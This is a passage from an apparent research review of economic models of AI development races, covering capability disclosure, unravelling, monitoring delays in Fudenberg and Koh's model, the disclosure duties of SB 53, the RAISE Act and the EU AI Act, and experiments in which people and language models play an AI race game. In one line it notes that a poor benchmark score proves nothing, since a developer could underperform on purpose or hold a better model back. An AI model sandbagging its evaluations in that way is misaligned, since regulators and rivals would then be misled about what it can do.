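| No reports | 25% | 25% |
| Report above 0.9 | 26% | 22% |
| Report above 0.7 | 33% | 15% |
| Report above 0.5 | 34% | 16% |
| Report above 0.3 | 49% | 20% |
| Capabilities fully public | 33% to 49% | 9% |

With substitutes, every disclosure rule lowers the risk of disaster, assuming as before that disaster requires both developers to race and that neither randomises when capabilities are public. With complements, every rule raises the risk, but a rule that applies only to the top tenth of developers has almost no effect, because developers above 0.9 would have raced anyway and a developer usually sees no disclosure from its rival to react to.

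The range in the last row arises because, when capabilities are public, two developers between 0.3 and 0.7 can either both race or both hold back. A disclosure threshold can remove this ambiguity. If the cutoff is 0.7 and neither developer has reported, each knows that the other is below 0.7. Developers below 0.3 always hold back, which makes holding back better for those slightly above 0.3, then for those slightly above them, and so on until nobody below 0.7 races. If the cutoff is 0.3 and both have reported, each knows that the other is above 0.3. Developers above 0.7 always race, which makes racing better for those slightly below 0.7, and so on until everyone above 0.3 races. The 0.7 cutoff therefore leads to the safest outcome possible under full disclosure, and the 0.3 cutoff leads to the most dangerous.

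In the linear example, the effect of a threshold on the variance of effort is proportional to the share of the variance in capability that the report reveals. If capabilities are evenly spread, a threshold in the middle reveals 75 percent of the variance, and one that separates the top tenth from the rest reveals 27 percent.

A reporting threshold can also lead the weaker developer to try harder than the stronger one. Suppose capabilities are evenly spread between 1 and 2, with $b=0.5$ and a cutoff of 1.5. A developer with capability 1.51 reports, and its rival with capability 1.49 does not. The rival knows only that it faces a developer in the upper half, so it overestimates the competition and chooses an effort of 3.07. The stronger developer knows only that its rival is in the lower half, so it underestimates the competition and chooses 2.93. Both strategies are monotone, since either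 developer would try harder at a higher capability whatever the other reported. But comparing their efforts after the report would wrongly suggest that the rival is more capable.

A regulator could also withhold detail by publishing an industry index instead of individual results. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) finds cases where the best disclosure for firms reveals only a weighted combination of market conditions and competitors' types. With substitutes, that disclosure makes firms' actions move in opposite directions as much as possible. This would suit a regulator worried about all developers racing at once, but not one worried about the fastest developer.

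### Several equilibria

If a race has several equilibria, the sign of a policy's effect can depend on which one developers play before and after it. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno's theorem shows that for every monotone equilibrium with less accurate signals, there is a more spread-out one with more accurate signals, but not that developers will move from the first to the second. An analyst can compare the greatest equilibria before and after the policy, or the least equilibria, but the relevant comparison may be neither of these if the policy itself shifts expectations.

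Disclosure can also create extra equilibria. Vives gives an example in which many firms decide whether to adopt a technology that is more valuable when others adopt it. Each knows its own cost, which is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and has correlation $\rho$ with any other firm's cost. If $\alpha$ measures the strength of the complementarity, there is only one equilibrium when

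$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\ <\ \sigma\sqrt{2\pi}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\sigma=0.25$ and an average cost of 0.5, there are three equilibria if costs are independent but only one if their correlation is 0.5. High correlation helps make the equilibrium unique because a firm then learns a lot about other firms' costs from its own, but little about whether they are slightly higher or lower. The firm remains unsure how many others will adopt, so its choice depends less on what it expects them to do. If the correlation is perfect, this uncertainty disappears and there are again several equilibria whenever the cost is between 0 and 1.

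In 1993, Carlsson and van Damme used small doubts of this kind to select an equilibrium in what economists now call global games. Suppose two AI developers have the same capability $x$, each measures it with a tiny independent error, and they have the payoffs from the original example with complements. A developer at the point of switching thinks its rival is equally likely to have measured a higher or a lower value, so it races if $x$ is above 0.5. Now suppose a regulator announces $x$ exactly. For any value between 0.3 and 0.7, both racing and both holding back become equilibria. The announcement therefore makes a dangerous race possible at 0.4, where both developers would otherwise hold back, and makes the safe outcome possible at 0.6, where both would otherwise race.

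### What a regulator would need to know

Knowing that more capable developers race harder does not settle most of these questions. A regulator first needs to establish whether developers' efforts are complements or substitutes. Both can produce identical conduct, as in the original example, so the regulator has to observe how developers respond when their rivals change. Vives and Vravosinos describe several statistical tests, including one based on how each firm's choices vary with an index of the pattern of complements or substitutes. They also cite a study of Belgian manufacturers in which large firms' prices responded strongly to competitors' prices and small firms' prices did not respond. If AI developers differ in the same way, a single value of $b$ will not describe the industry.

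A regulator also needs to know whose effort creates the danger and how quickly the danger accelerates. When efforts are complements, the same disclosure rule lowers a risk that is proportional to the highest effort and raises one that is proportional to the lowest. Safety testing can provide evidence about this. The calculation for an accident that any laboratory could cause on its own differs from the calculation for one that happens only when several deploy at once.

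The costs of extra effort affect whether disclosure raises or lowers average effort. A developer with spare chips may expand a great deal in response to a strong rival, while one without them can expand only a little. A regulator would want to know how much developers could speed up on learning they were behind, and how much they would slow down on learning they were ahead.

Developers may learn little from a disclosure rule if their capabilities are highly correlated, or if staff and leaks already carry information between them. A rule can also change what they try to find out. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) reports that when firms' private information is fixed, more precise public information can lower their total profit only if their actions are strong substitutes, but when firms choose freely what to learn, it can lower total profit only if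 their actions are strong complements. That result concerns profit, not danger, but it shows that an analyst can get the sign of a policy's effect wrong by assuming that developers will keep researching their rivals as before.

Finally, a regulator needs to know whether developers can respond to each other during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of mutual restraint, the agreement holds at any delay in detecting a breach if the hazard is high enough, and fails at any delay if the hazard is low enough. Publishing the capabilities of undeployed models can affect whether the agreement holds only when the hazard is between those levels.

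## Would developers reveal their capability by choice, and what do disclosure laws change?

Developers can choose to publish their own test results, but race models usually take it as given whether capabilities are private or public. If all developers would publish voluntarily, a disclosure law has no effect, and capabilities become public even in a race that would be safer if they stayed hidden.

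### How silence gives a developer away

A claim is verifiable if a developer can make it only when it is true, for example because an outside laboratory has confirmed the result. The developer can stay silent or be vague, but it can't lie. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives conditions under which players reveal everything when they can make such claims before a game begins.

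Suppose developer A's capability is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and its rival B races less hard when it thinks A is strong. If A always stayed silent, B would assume the average, 3, so A would rather prove its capability if it is 5. B would then take silence to mean a capability between 1 and 4, with an average of 2.5, so A would also gain by proving a capability of 3 or 4. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so A would prove a capability of 2 as well. A therefore stays silent only if its capability is 1, and B infers this from the silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

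If B instead races harder when it thinks A is strong, A wants to look weak. The weakest developer reveals its capability first, then the next weakest does, and B comes to infer that a developer that reveals nothing is strong.

Monotone play helps determine which of these happens. If stronger developers race harder and efforts are complements, a rival that learns a developer is strong will race harder too, so developers want to look weak. If efforts are substitutes, the rival will ease off, so developers want to look strong. Both cases assume that a developer is always better off when its rival eases off.

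Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) generalised the argument in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* by asking which types would like to pass for which others. Rivals can discourage vague statements by attributing each one to a "worst case type", a type that could have made the statement but that no other type able to make it would want to pass for. That type is the weakest developer in the first example and the strongest in the second.

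Sometimes no such type exists. A weak developer may want to look strong to scare its rival off, while a strong one wants to look weak to keep its rival complacent. However the rival interprets silence, one of them gains by staying silent. A form of single crossing rules this out by requiring that whenever a low type gains by claiming to be high instead of low, a high type does too. Then if the weak developer wants to pass for the strong one, the strong one prefers to be seen as strong, so the two can't each want to pass for the other. Hagenbach and colleagues show that the same condition rules out longer cycles, in which each type wants to pass for the next.

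They also report a result by Vives and Van Zandt for games of complements with monotone equilibria. If rivals' effort always hurts a player, or always helps it, such a game has an equilibrium with full disclosure.

### When nobody wants to go first

Full disclosure can be one of multiple equilibria. This happens in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when there are two developers with maximum enmity and capabilities uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, although the calculation is not in their paper.

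If both developers are expected to publish their capability, and each assumes a silent rival has the highest possible capability, neither gains by hiding, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. Hiding doesn't help because a weaker rival that expects to lose gives up all its safety, and a silent developer then has to be just as reckless to win as one that published.

Now suppose both developers are expected to stay silent. A developer with capability $x$ wins with probability $x$ and is safe with probability $x/2$, so its payoff is $x^2/2$. If it alone publishes, its rival knows what it has to beat. In the resulting equilibrium, the developer that published can do no better than choose a score $b$ that beats only rivals with capabilities below $b$. Its payoff is then $(x-b)b$, which is at most $x^2/4$. Publishing therefore halves its payoff, from 0.18 to 0.09 at a capability of 0.6, so silence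 is also an equilibrium.

In other contests, every equilibrium leads to full revelation. Ewerhart and Lareida (2024) proved this in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests* for contests in which no contestant can recover their effort, luck affects who wins, and one contestant is the clear favourite, in a sense they call uniform asymmetry.

The earlier contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort shows why. If the rival values the prize at 1 and both sides know each other's values, the rival's effort depends on the developer's value as follows.

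| Developer's value for the prize | Rival's effort |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.16 |
| 1/2 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.16 |

A developer's rival tries hardest when the two are equally capable. An underdog therefore wants to look weaker, so that the favourite relaxes, and a favourite wants to look stronger, so that the underdog gives up. The weakest possible underdog and the strongest possible favourite disclose their capability first, and the others then disclose theirs.

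Ewerhart and Lareida's result does not require a clear favourite if only one developer's value is unknown. The rival can treat silence as a sign that the two are evenly matched, which is the interpretation that makes it try hardest. The result may fail when both values are unknown and come from similar distributions, because neither developer knows whether looking stronger or weaker would help it. Leading AI companies with similar resources could be in this position.

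The result still holds when developers' private information is correlated, although correlation can rule out monotone play in all-pay contests. The result can fail if developers can commit in advance. A group of developers might all prefer secrecy before they know how capable they are, yet each might want to publish once it finds out, so only a binding agreement made beforehand would keep them silent.

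### Proof that is costly or missing

Proof usually costs something. A developer may have to pay for tests, give outsiders access or reveal part of its method. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and being thought to have capability $t$ is worth $t$. If proof costs $c$ and only developers above $x$ provide it, rivals assume that a silent developer has capability $x/2$. A developer at the threshold is indifferent when

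$$x-c=\frac{x}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=2c.$$

If publishing reduces a developer's payoff by 0.2, developers with capability above 0.4 publish and the rest stay silent. Rivals know only that a silent developer is in the bottom 40 percent.

Unravelling also stops early if some developers have nothing to show. A laboratory may not have finished its tests, or may have no benchmark that measures what its system does well. If a share $q$ of developers lack proof for reasons unrelated to capability, those that have proof publish only above

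$$x=\frac{\sqrt q}{1+\sqrt q}.$$

If one developer in five has no proof, the threshold is 0.31. Weaker developers can then hide among those that could not have spoken.

Whether developers disclose also depends on what they can prove. According to Hagenbach and colleagues, if every type wants to look stronger, each needs to be able to prove only that it is at least as capable as it is. A benchmark score does this, because a weaker model could not have achieved it. If every type wants to look weaker, each must be able to prove that it is no more capable than it is. A poor score doesn't prove this, because the developer could have underperformed on purpose or kept a better model back.

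Unravelling is therefore less likely when efforts are complements, even though each weak developer would like to calm its rivals. An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal systems could prove that the company is weak, but only if the evaluator was confident that it had seen everything.

Ewerhart and Lareida found that contestants always ignore unsupported claims, even when a trustworthy third party passes them on, since the third party can deliver a message faithfully without knowing whether it is true.

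### Close rivals and distant ones

*Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2018) studies costly proof of ability in a contest where rivals try hardest against an equal. A newcomer of unknown ability faces an incumbent whose ability everyone knows. Before the contest, the newcomer can make a costly display that does nothing to help it win. The display costs less for a more able newcomer.

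Denter and colleagues find that there is always an equilibrium in which only exceptionally able newcomers, if any, display their ability. A newcomer that is slightly better than the incumbent stays quiet, because news of its ability would make the incumbent try harder. A very weak newcomer would like the incumbent to know how weak it is, but a convincing display would be too great a burden. In their example, a mystery swimmer enters a school competition. A past champion who can only just beat the schoolchildren should hide his identity, while a current Olympic champion should reveal his so that the children don't bother to train.

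In an AI race, this would mean that a developer far ahead publicises its results while one slightly ahead keeps them quiet. Rivals would then mostly hear news that makes them ease off. Denter and colleagues find that showing off reduces total effort, so they consider a social norm against it useful when society wants more effort. If racing is dangerous, society wants less effort, and the same result is an argument for letting a developer that is far ahead advertise its lead.

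AI companies' results also reach customers, investors and potential employees, who prefer a strong company. A company may therefore publish impressive results even if they lead its rivals to compete harder. A model in which rivals are the only audience will underestimate how often developers advertise their strength. For the same reason, published results are weak evidence that developers expect their rivals to compete less hard.

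### Signals through conduct

What developers release also reveals their capability, though imperfectly. Athey's fifth theorem covers a game of this kind, in which one player acts and the other sees a noisy signal of the action before responding. In her example, a firm sets a low price to suggest that its costs are low. A potential competitor sees the effect on the market but cannot separate it from random changes in demand.

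In the theorem, the second player's type is the signal it receives. A monotone equilibrium exists if the following conditions hold, along with Athey's usual technical assumptions.

- Each player's payoff is supermodular in its own action and its own type.
- As the other player's action or type rises, the gain from a higher action never changes from positive to negative.
- The types are affiliated, and every combination of types is possible.

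In a monotone equilibrium of a race, more capable developers make more impressive releases, and rivals take higher actions in response to better releases. The higher action can be either racing harder or easing off, because the analyst chooses how to order the actions. The conditions for such an equilibrium can fail if a rival relaxes after a weak release, races after a strong one and gives up after an overwhelming one, because its gain from racing then changes sign twice as releases improve.

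Noise weakens the incentive to signal. Suppose convincing a rival that it is outclassed is worth 10 to a developer. If a flagship release convinces the rival 80 percent of the time and a modest release 30 percent of the time, the flagship is worth an extra 5. Developers will choose the flagship if it costs them less than 5 more to produce. If noise changes the chances to 60 and 50 percent, the extra value falls to 1, and only developers whose extra cost is below 1 will choose it.

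Noise also prevents the extreme inferences that cause unravelling. Every type can produce every signal, so a rival never has to decide what to believe after a signal it thought impossible. It revises its estimate a little after each signal, and the race stays between the cases of private and public information.

### Breakthroughs during a race

In a long race, developers can choose repeatedly whether to reveal or hide what they have found. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

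Secrecy matters because a rival that hears of a breakthrough may change its strategy. Suppose winning with the old technology takes a year on average, while finding the new one takes six months and using it to win takes another three. Both firms start by looking for the new technology because it is faster overall. But if one firm learns that the other has found it, it switches to the old technology, which gives it a 20 percent chance of winning, compared with about 17 percent if it keeps looking. The model has no disasters, but a safety regulator would worry if a rival's success made a developer abandon a careful approach for a quick one.

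Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal breakthroughs when the prize for winning is large and the law strongly protects prior use. This protection lets a firm that secretly made a discovery keep using it after someone else patents it. Firms patent and license their breakthroughs when the protection is weak, but when it is strong they do so only if the prize is moderate. An AI company that keeps a training method secret can usually go on using it, so a large prize could also favour concealment in AI.

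Whether a firm discloses a breakthrough can also depend on when it makes it. In Song and Zhao (2018), *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, two firms do not know whether the first stage of a project is possible, and a firm that has found nothing after long enough gives up. A firm that solves the stage early discloses the solution to collect the reward before its rival does, but one that solves it later keeps quiet because its discouraged rival may soon quit.

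Early in the race, silence therefore shows that a rival has not succeeded, but later it might mean that the rival has succeeded and is hiding it. Song and Zhao contrast this with another model, in which researchers hold results back at first and publish them once they have matured. The order of disclosure and concealment depends on whether waiting discourages rivals or improves the result.

A leader could also share discoveries in exchange for restraint, as in the pacts analysed in *The IAEA Solution*, where a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and receives the leader's other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so such a pact can work even where a promise of payment would not be credible. The pact does not need perfect monitoring, but when the rewards for leading are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and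 laggard is neither too large nor too small.

### How quickly must rivals find out?

Disclosure during a race also lets a developer respond if a rival breaks an agreement to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026) calculate how quickly the developer must learn of the breach. The two firms in their game face a risk of disaster once the leading deployed model gets ahead of safety research, and each learns of the other's new models only when they are deployed, after a delay of $L$.

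Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's progress. As before, $g$ is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum development speed. When firms are "pacing", both advance at $g$. The result below assumes that the disaster hazard $\lambda$ is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

- If $\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, no delay is short enough to sustain pacing.
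- If $\lambda$ is at least $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ but below $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium only if $L$ is no longer than some limit $L^*$.
- If $\lambda\geq(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium at any delay.

The lower boundary comes from the case where a firm cheats and its rival responds at once. Both then race, so the firm's profit grows faster by only $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. The upper boundary comes from the case where the rival never finds out. The firm's profit then grows faster by $(1-g)\alpha$, and if even that does not make up for the hazard, the firm has no reason to cheat.

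Between the boundaries, a firm that cheats gains the larger amount until its rival finds out and then keeps its lead while both race. The limit $L^*$ is the delay at which this is worth exactly as much as continued pacing. For a constant hazard, their condition gives

$$L^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\beta(1-g)\,[\,r-g(\alpha-\beta)\,]}{[\,r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda\,]\,[\,(1-g)\alpha-\lambda\,]},\qquad k=r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda,$$

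where $r$ is the discount rate and $k$ is not zero. The next table uses illustrative annual rates of $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.4$ and $r=0.15$, with $g=0.4$.

| Annual hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.07 | 4 months |
| 0.08 | 9 months |
| 0.10 | 17 months |
| 0.20 | 5.4 years |
| 0.30 or more | Any |

If the hazard is 0.07 and companies use new models internally for six months before releasing them, pacing fails. Pacing could last if an evaluator inside each company told rivals about new capabilities within three months. At a hazard of 0.05 or 0.30, the evaluator would make no difference.

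Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every disclosure delay, so prompt disclosure can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it. The calculation also assumes that both firms know the hazard. A firm that thinks the hazard is 0.05 will race even if its rival thinks it is 0.10 and would prefer to slow down.

In this model, firms need to observe whether a rival has sped up, and they learn little about that from a single report on who is ahead. Such a report could still make developers less careful if it shows that the race is close, as happens in one-shot models. Frequent reports are more useful for restraint, but each one also shows rivals how close they are.

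Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* gives a numerical example of how detecting a rival's stop faster can backfire when firms distrust each other. Each firm believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. Stopping immediately can be an equilibrium if a firm takes more than about 2.3 units of time, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, but only if the level of trust falls within a narrow range.

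### What the laws make developers disclose

Existing disclosure laws mostly cover dangers and safety practices. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining their safety practices for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. These disclosures are mainly evidence of danger, and the public and rivals see them at the same time. They can also reveal capability, but by then rivals can start testing the model themselves.

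Under SB 53, large developers must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send the summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

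In the example with a hazard of 0.07, three months would be soon enough to sustain pacing, but only if rivals saw the information. Under SB 53, only the regulator sees it. In addition, the summaries are about catastrophic risk, and a company could speed up considerably without its assessment of that risk changing.

A regulator that receives private reports could share some of the information in them. *Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014) studies a contest organiser that commits in advance to a rule for disclosing information about one contestant. If the contestant can be only one of two types, either full disclosure or no disclosure is best for the organiser. With more types, partial disclosure may do better. SB 53 has no such rule for capability. From 2027 it requires the office to publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. The summary pools some evidence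 of danger, but too slowly to help a developer decide whether to release a model next month.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Starting January 1, 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Faster incident reports give the regulator earlier evidence of danger, but they do not show rivals which developer is ahead.

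The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of capability. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models that pose systemic risk.

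This resembles the threshold rules analysed earlier, with computing power as a proxy for capability. Rivals learn something from a threshold only if they were unsure which side of it a developer was on. Every leading company trains models with well over $10^{25}$ operations, so the list gives almost no information about which company is ahead.

Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. This forecast would greatly interest a rival, but it goes to the regulator. The public gets summaries only where they are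 needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

On capability, the three laws therefore leave developers in largely the same position as voluntary disclosure would, but they may change how much rivals believe developers' claims. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes safety claims somewhat less like cheap talk and more like verifiable evidence. But the penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and the rule does not stop a developer from understating its general capability.

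A court ruling or an act of Congress could remove the state laws, but an executive order alone can't. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a national framework that would override many of them. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act sought to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but not the duties for general-purpose models. Without the state laws, those duties would still apply to models on the EU market, but American regulators would lose their regular reports on models that companies use only internally.

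## Do people and organisations behave as the models predict?

The models predict that competitors try harder when they privately know they are more able. In most versions of the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described, weaker competitors take more risk. The evidence on both predictions comes from laboratory games and past arms races, not from AI developers.

### Effort in contests with private ability

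Noussair and Silver (2006), in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, studied contests among six bidders who each knew only their own value for the prize. The bidders spent significantly more than the equilibrium predicts, though their bids moved closer to it over time. Rentschler and Turocy (2017) report in a preliminary draft, *Tu mihi soli places*, that many of the bidders were bankrupt by the end of the session.

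*Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (Müller and Schotter, 2010) describes four-person contests in which each contestant privately knew how costly effort was for them. Low-ability contestants made little or no effort, and high-ability ones made more than theory predicts. In theory, effort rises smoothly with ability. The split was not visible in the averages. Müller and Schotter attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain.

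*Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports a similar mix of very cautious and very aggressive spending, whether or not the prize was worth the same to everyone. When part of the prize's value was the same for everyone, contestants often spent more than they could expect the prize to be worth if they won.

An all-or-nothing rule, such as "race at 0.5 or above", can still be monotone. If developers behave this way, news about a rival will have little effect on most of them and a large effect on any that are close to giving up. A model in which effort changes smoothly would not predict this.

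Rentschler and Turocy tested monotone play directly, including in contests with correlated types. They recruited 200 people at a Guatemalan university and had them play 40 all-pay auctions in fixed pairs. Before each auction, each player privately drew a value of either 15 or 30 quetzales. In some sessions, the draw was the player's own value for the prize. In others, the prize was worth the same to both players, and the draw was a clue to whether it was worth 15 or 30.

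Rentschler and Turocy measured monotonicity by comparing every bid a player made after a high draw with every bid the same player made after a low one. The table shows how often the high-draw bid was larger, which would be about 50 percent of the time for a player who ignored the draw.

| What the draw showed | Chance that the rival had the same draw | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own value | 50% | 100% | 87.7% |
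| Own value | 52% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Own value | 82% | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| Clue to a shared value | 52% | 100% | 69.3% |
| Clue to a shared value | 82% | 79.4% | 77.4% |

When players knew their own values, their bids mostly rose with them. With independent values, for example, the typical pair bid about 13 quetzales more after a high draw than after a low one, close to the predicted 11. But players bid more than predicted after both draws, averaging 6.5 instead of 3.75 after a low draw and 19 instead of 15 after a high one.

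Theory predicts that monotone play breaks down in the third row. A high draw doubles the value of the prize but leaves only an 18 percent chance of meeting a low-draw rival, so Chi and colleagues' condition for monotone play fails. Monotonicity fell by only about 3 points instead of the predicted 16. The match with the prediction in that row may be a coincidence, since players' bids were noisy in every treatment.

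Correlation between values changed players' incentives much more than their bidding. Given how rivals actually bid, the best reply to a high draw was worth 8.5 quetzales more than the best reply to a low draw when values were independent, but only 1.3 more when they were highly correlated. A high draw therefore lost most of its advantage, as the theory predicts, but players went on bidding as if it hadn't.

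The results fit the theory least well when the draw was a weak clue to a shared value. Players then raised their bids by about 4.5 quetzales after a high draw, instead of the predicted 11.7. More accurate draws also made bidding more monotone, although the theory predicts the opposite because more accurate draws are more correlated across players. Developers might likewise respond less to weak evidence about something they share, such as market size, than to knowledge of their own capability.

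Disclosure can also affect effort in a way that the race models leave out. Rentschler and Turocy describe a 2012 experiment by Hyndman and colleagues in which people overbid whether or not the experimenters revealed the winning bid, but overbid more when it was revealed. They may have done so because they expected to regret losing by a small margin. A developer that expects to learn exactly how close it came might race harder for the same reason.

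### Falling behind in an AI race game

None of these contests involved a choice between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied that choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July. They recruited 471 people online to play as rival AI companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

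Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

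Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels, and found no significant difference. They added the 10 percent treatment later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other traits, none of the differences from the 10 percent treatment is significant.

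Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that players took more risk when they fell behind, but their estimates support this only in some situations. The next table shows what their most detailed regression predicts for a player who would be equally likely to choose either action if the race were level.

| Choices in the previous round | Chance of unsafe play when one step behind | When one step ahead |
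|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 43% |
| Only the rival unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Only the player unsafe | 46% | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Players who fell behind tended to take more risks if they had played safe in the previous round, and fewer if they had played unsafe. A simpler regression, which assumes that position has the same effect in all four situations, finds no significant effect. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

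Even the first row may not reflect a fear of falling behind, because a player with no hope of winning faces no setback and can still collect the extra 1.4 points each round. Losers in Armstrong and colleagues' model also face no penalty for recklessness.

The rival's previous choice was the strongest predictor of unsafe play. If a player otherwise had a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe action, an unsafe choice by the rival raised that chance to about 70 percent in the next round. This is consistent with strategic complementarity, but it could also arise because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In a model that allows for such differences between pairs, the estimated response to the rival is less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

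The two players could see each other's progress, choices and accumulated risk, so the experiment tested behaviour under public information. Both also had the same capability, and one could get ahead only by making more unsafe choices. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether people who privately know they are more capable race harder or take more precautions.

### Language models in the same game

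In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent.

The language models also differed in how they responded to risk. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in 54 percent of rounds when it was 90 percent, while GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 12 to 15 percent of rounds regardless of the risk. People responded far less to risk than theory predicts. Under its main settings, Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts that play will be unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent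 of the time at the three risk levels. It comes close to what people did only if strategies spread much more randomly.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and the model chose unsafe development 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that the reversal may be unrelated to how the model responds to its position. Unsafe choices move a company forward, so companies that take more risks are more likely to lead.

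The same problem affects comparisons between people. Human winners chose unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this does not mean leading made them reckless. An experimenter could test whether it did by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

The language models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the result of a move only 22 percent of the time. Without similar checks on the other seven, their choices are weak evidence about strategy and should not be taken to show how people or companies would choose.

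### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a wide or narrow capability gap.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to show how private information can make a state race because it wrongly believes it is far behind. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief with false boasts. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40. They blame the mistake for a rapid and risky American build-up to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. By their own figures, however, the United States added more than 950 of these after it knew it was ahead. Rivalry between the armed services, or the wish for a force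 that could survive a surprise attack, could explain the later growth better.

Sputnik is their example of public information revealing a close race. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the American programme higher priority, and it put a satellite into orbit in January 1958. But the launch also showed that the Soviet Union was ahead and had powerful rockets, which could have alarmed the United States even if the gap had been wide. The United States must also have done most of the work on its satellite before Sputnik, since it launched within four months.

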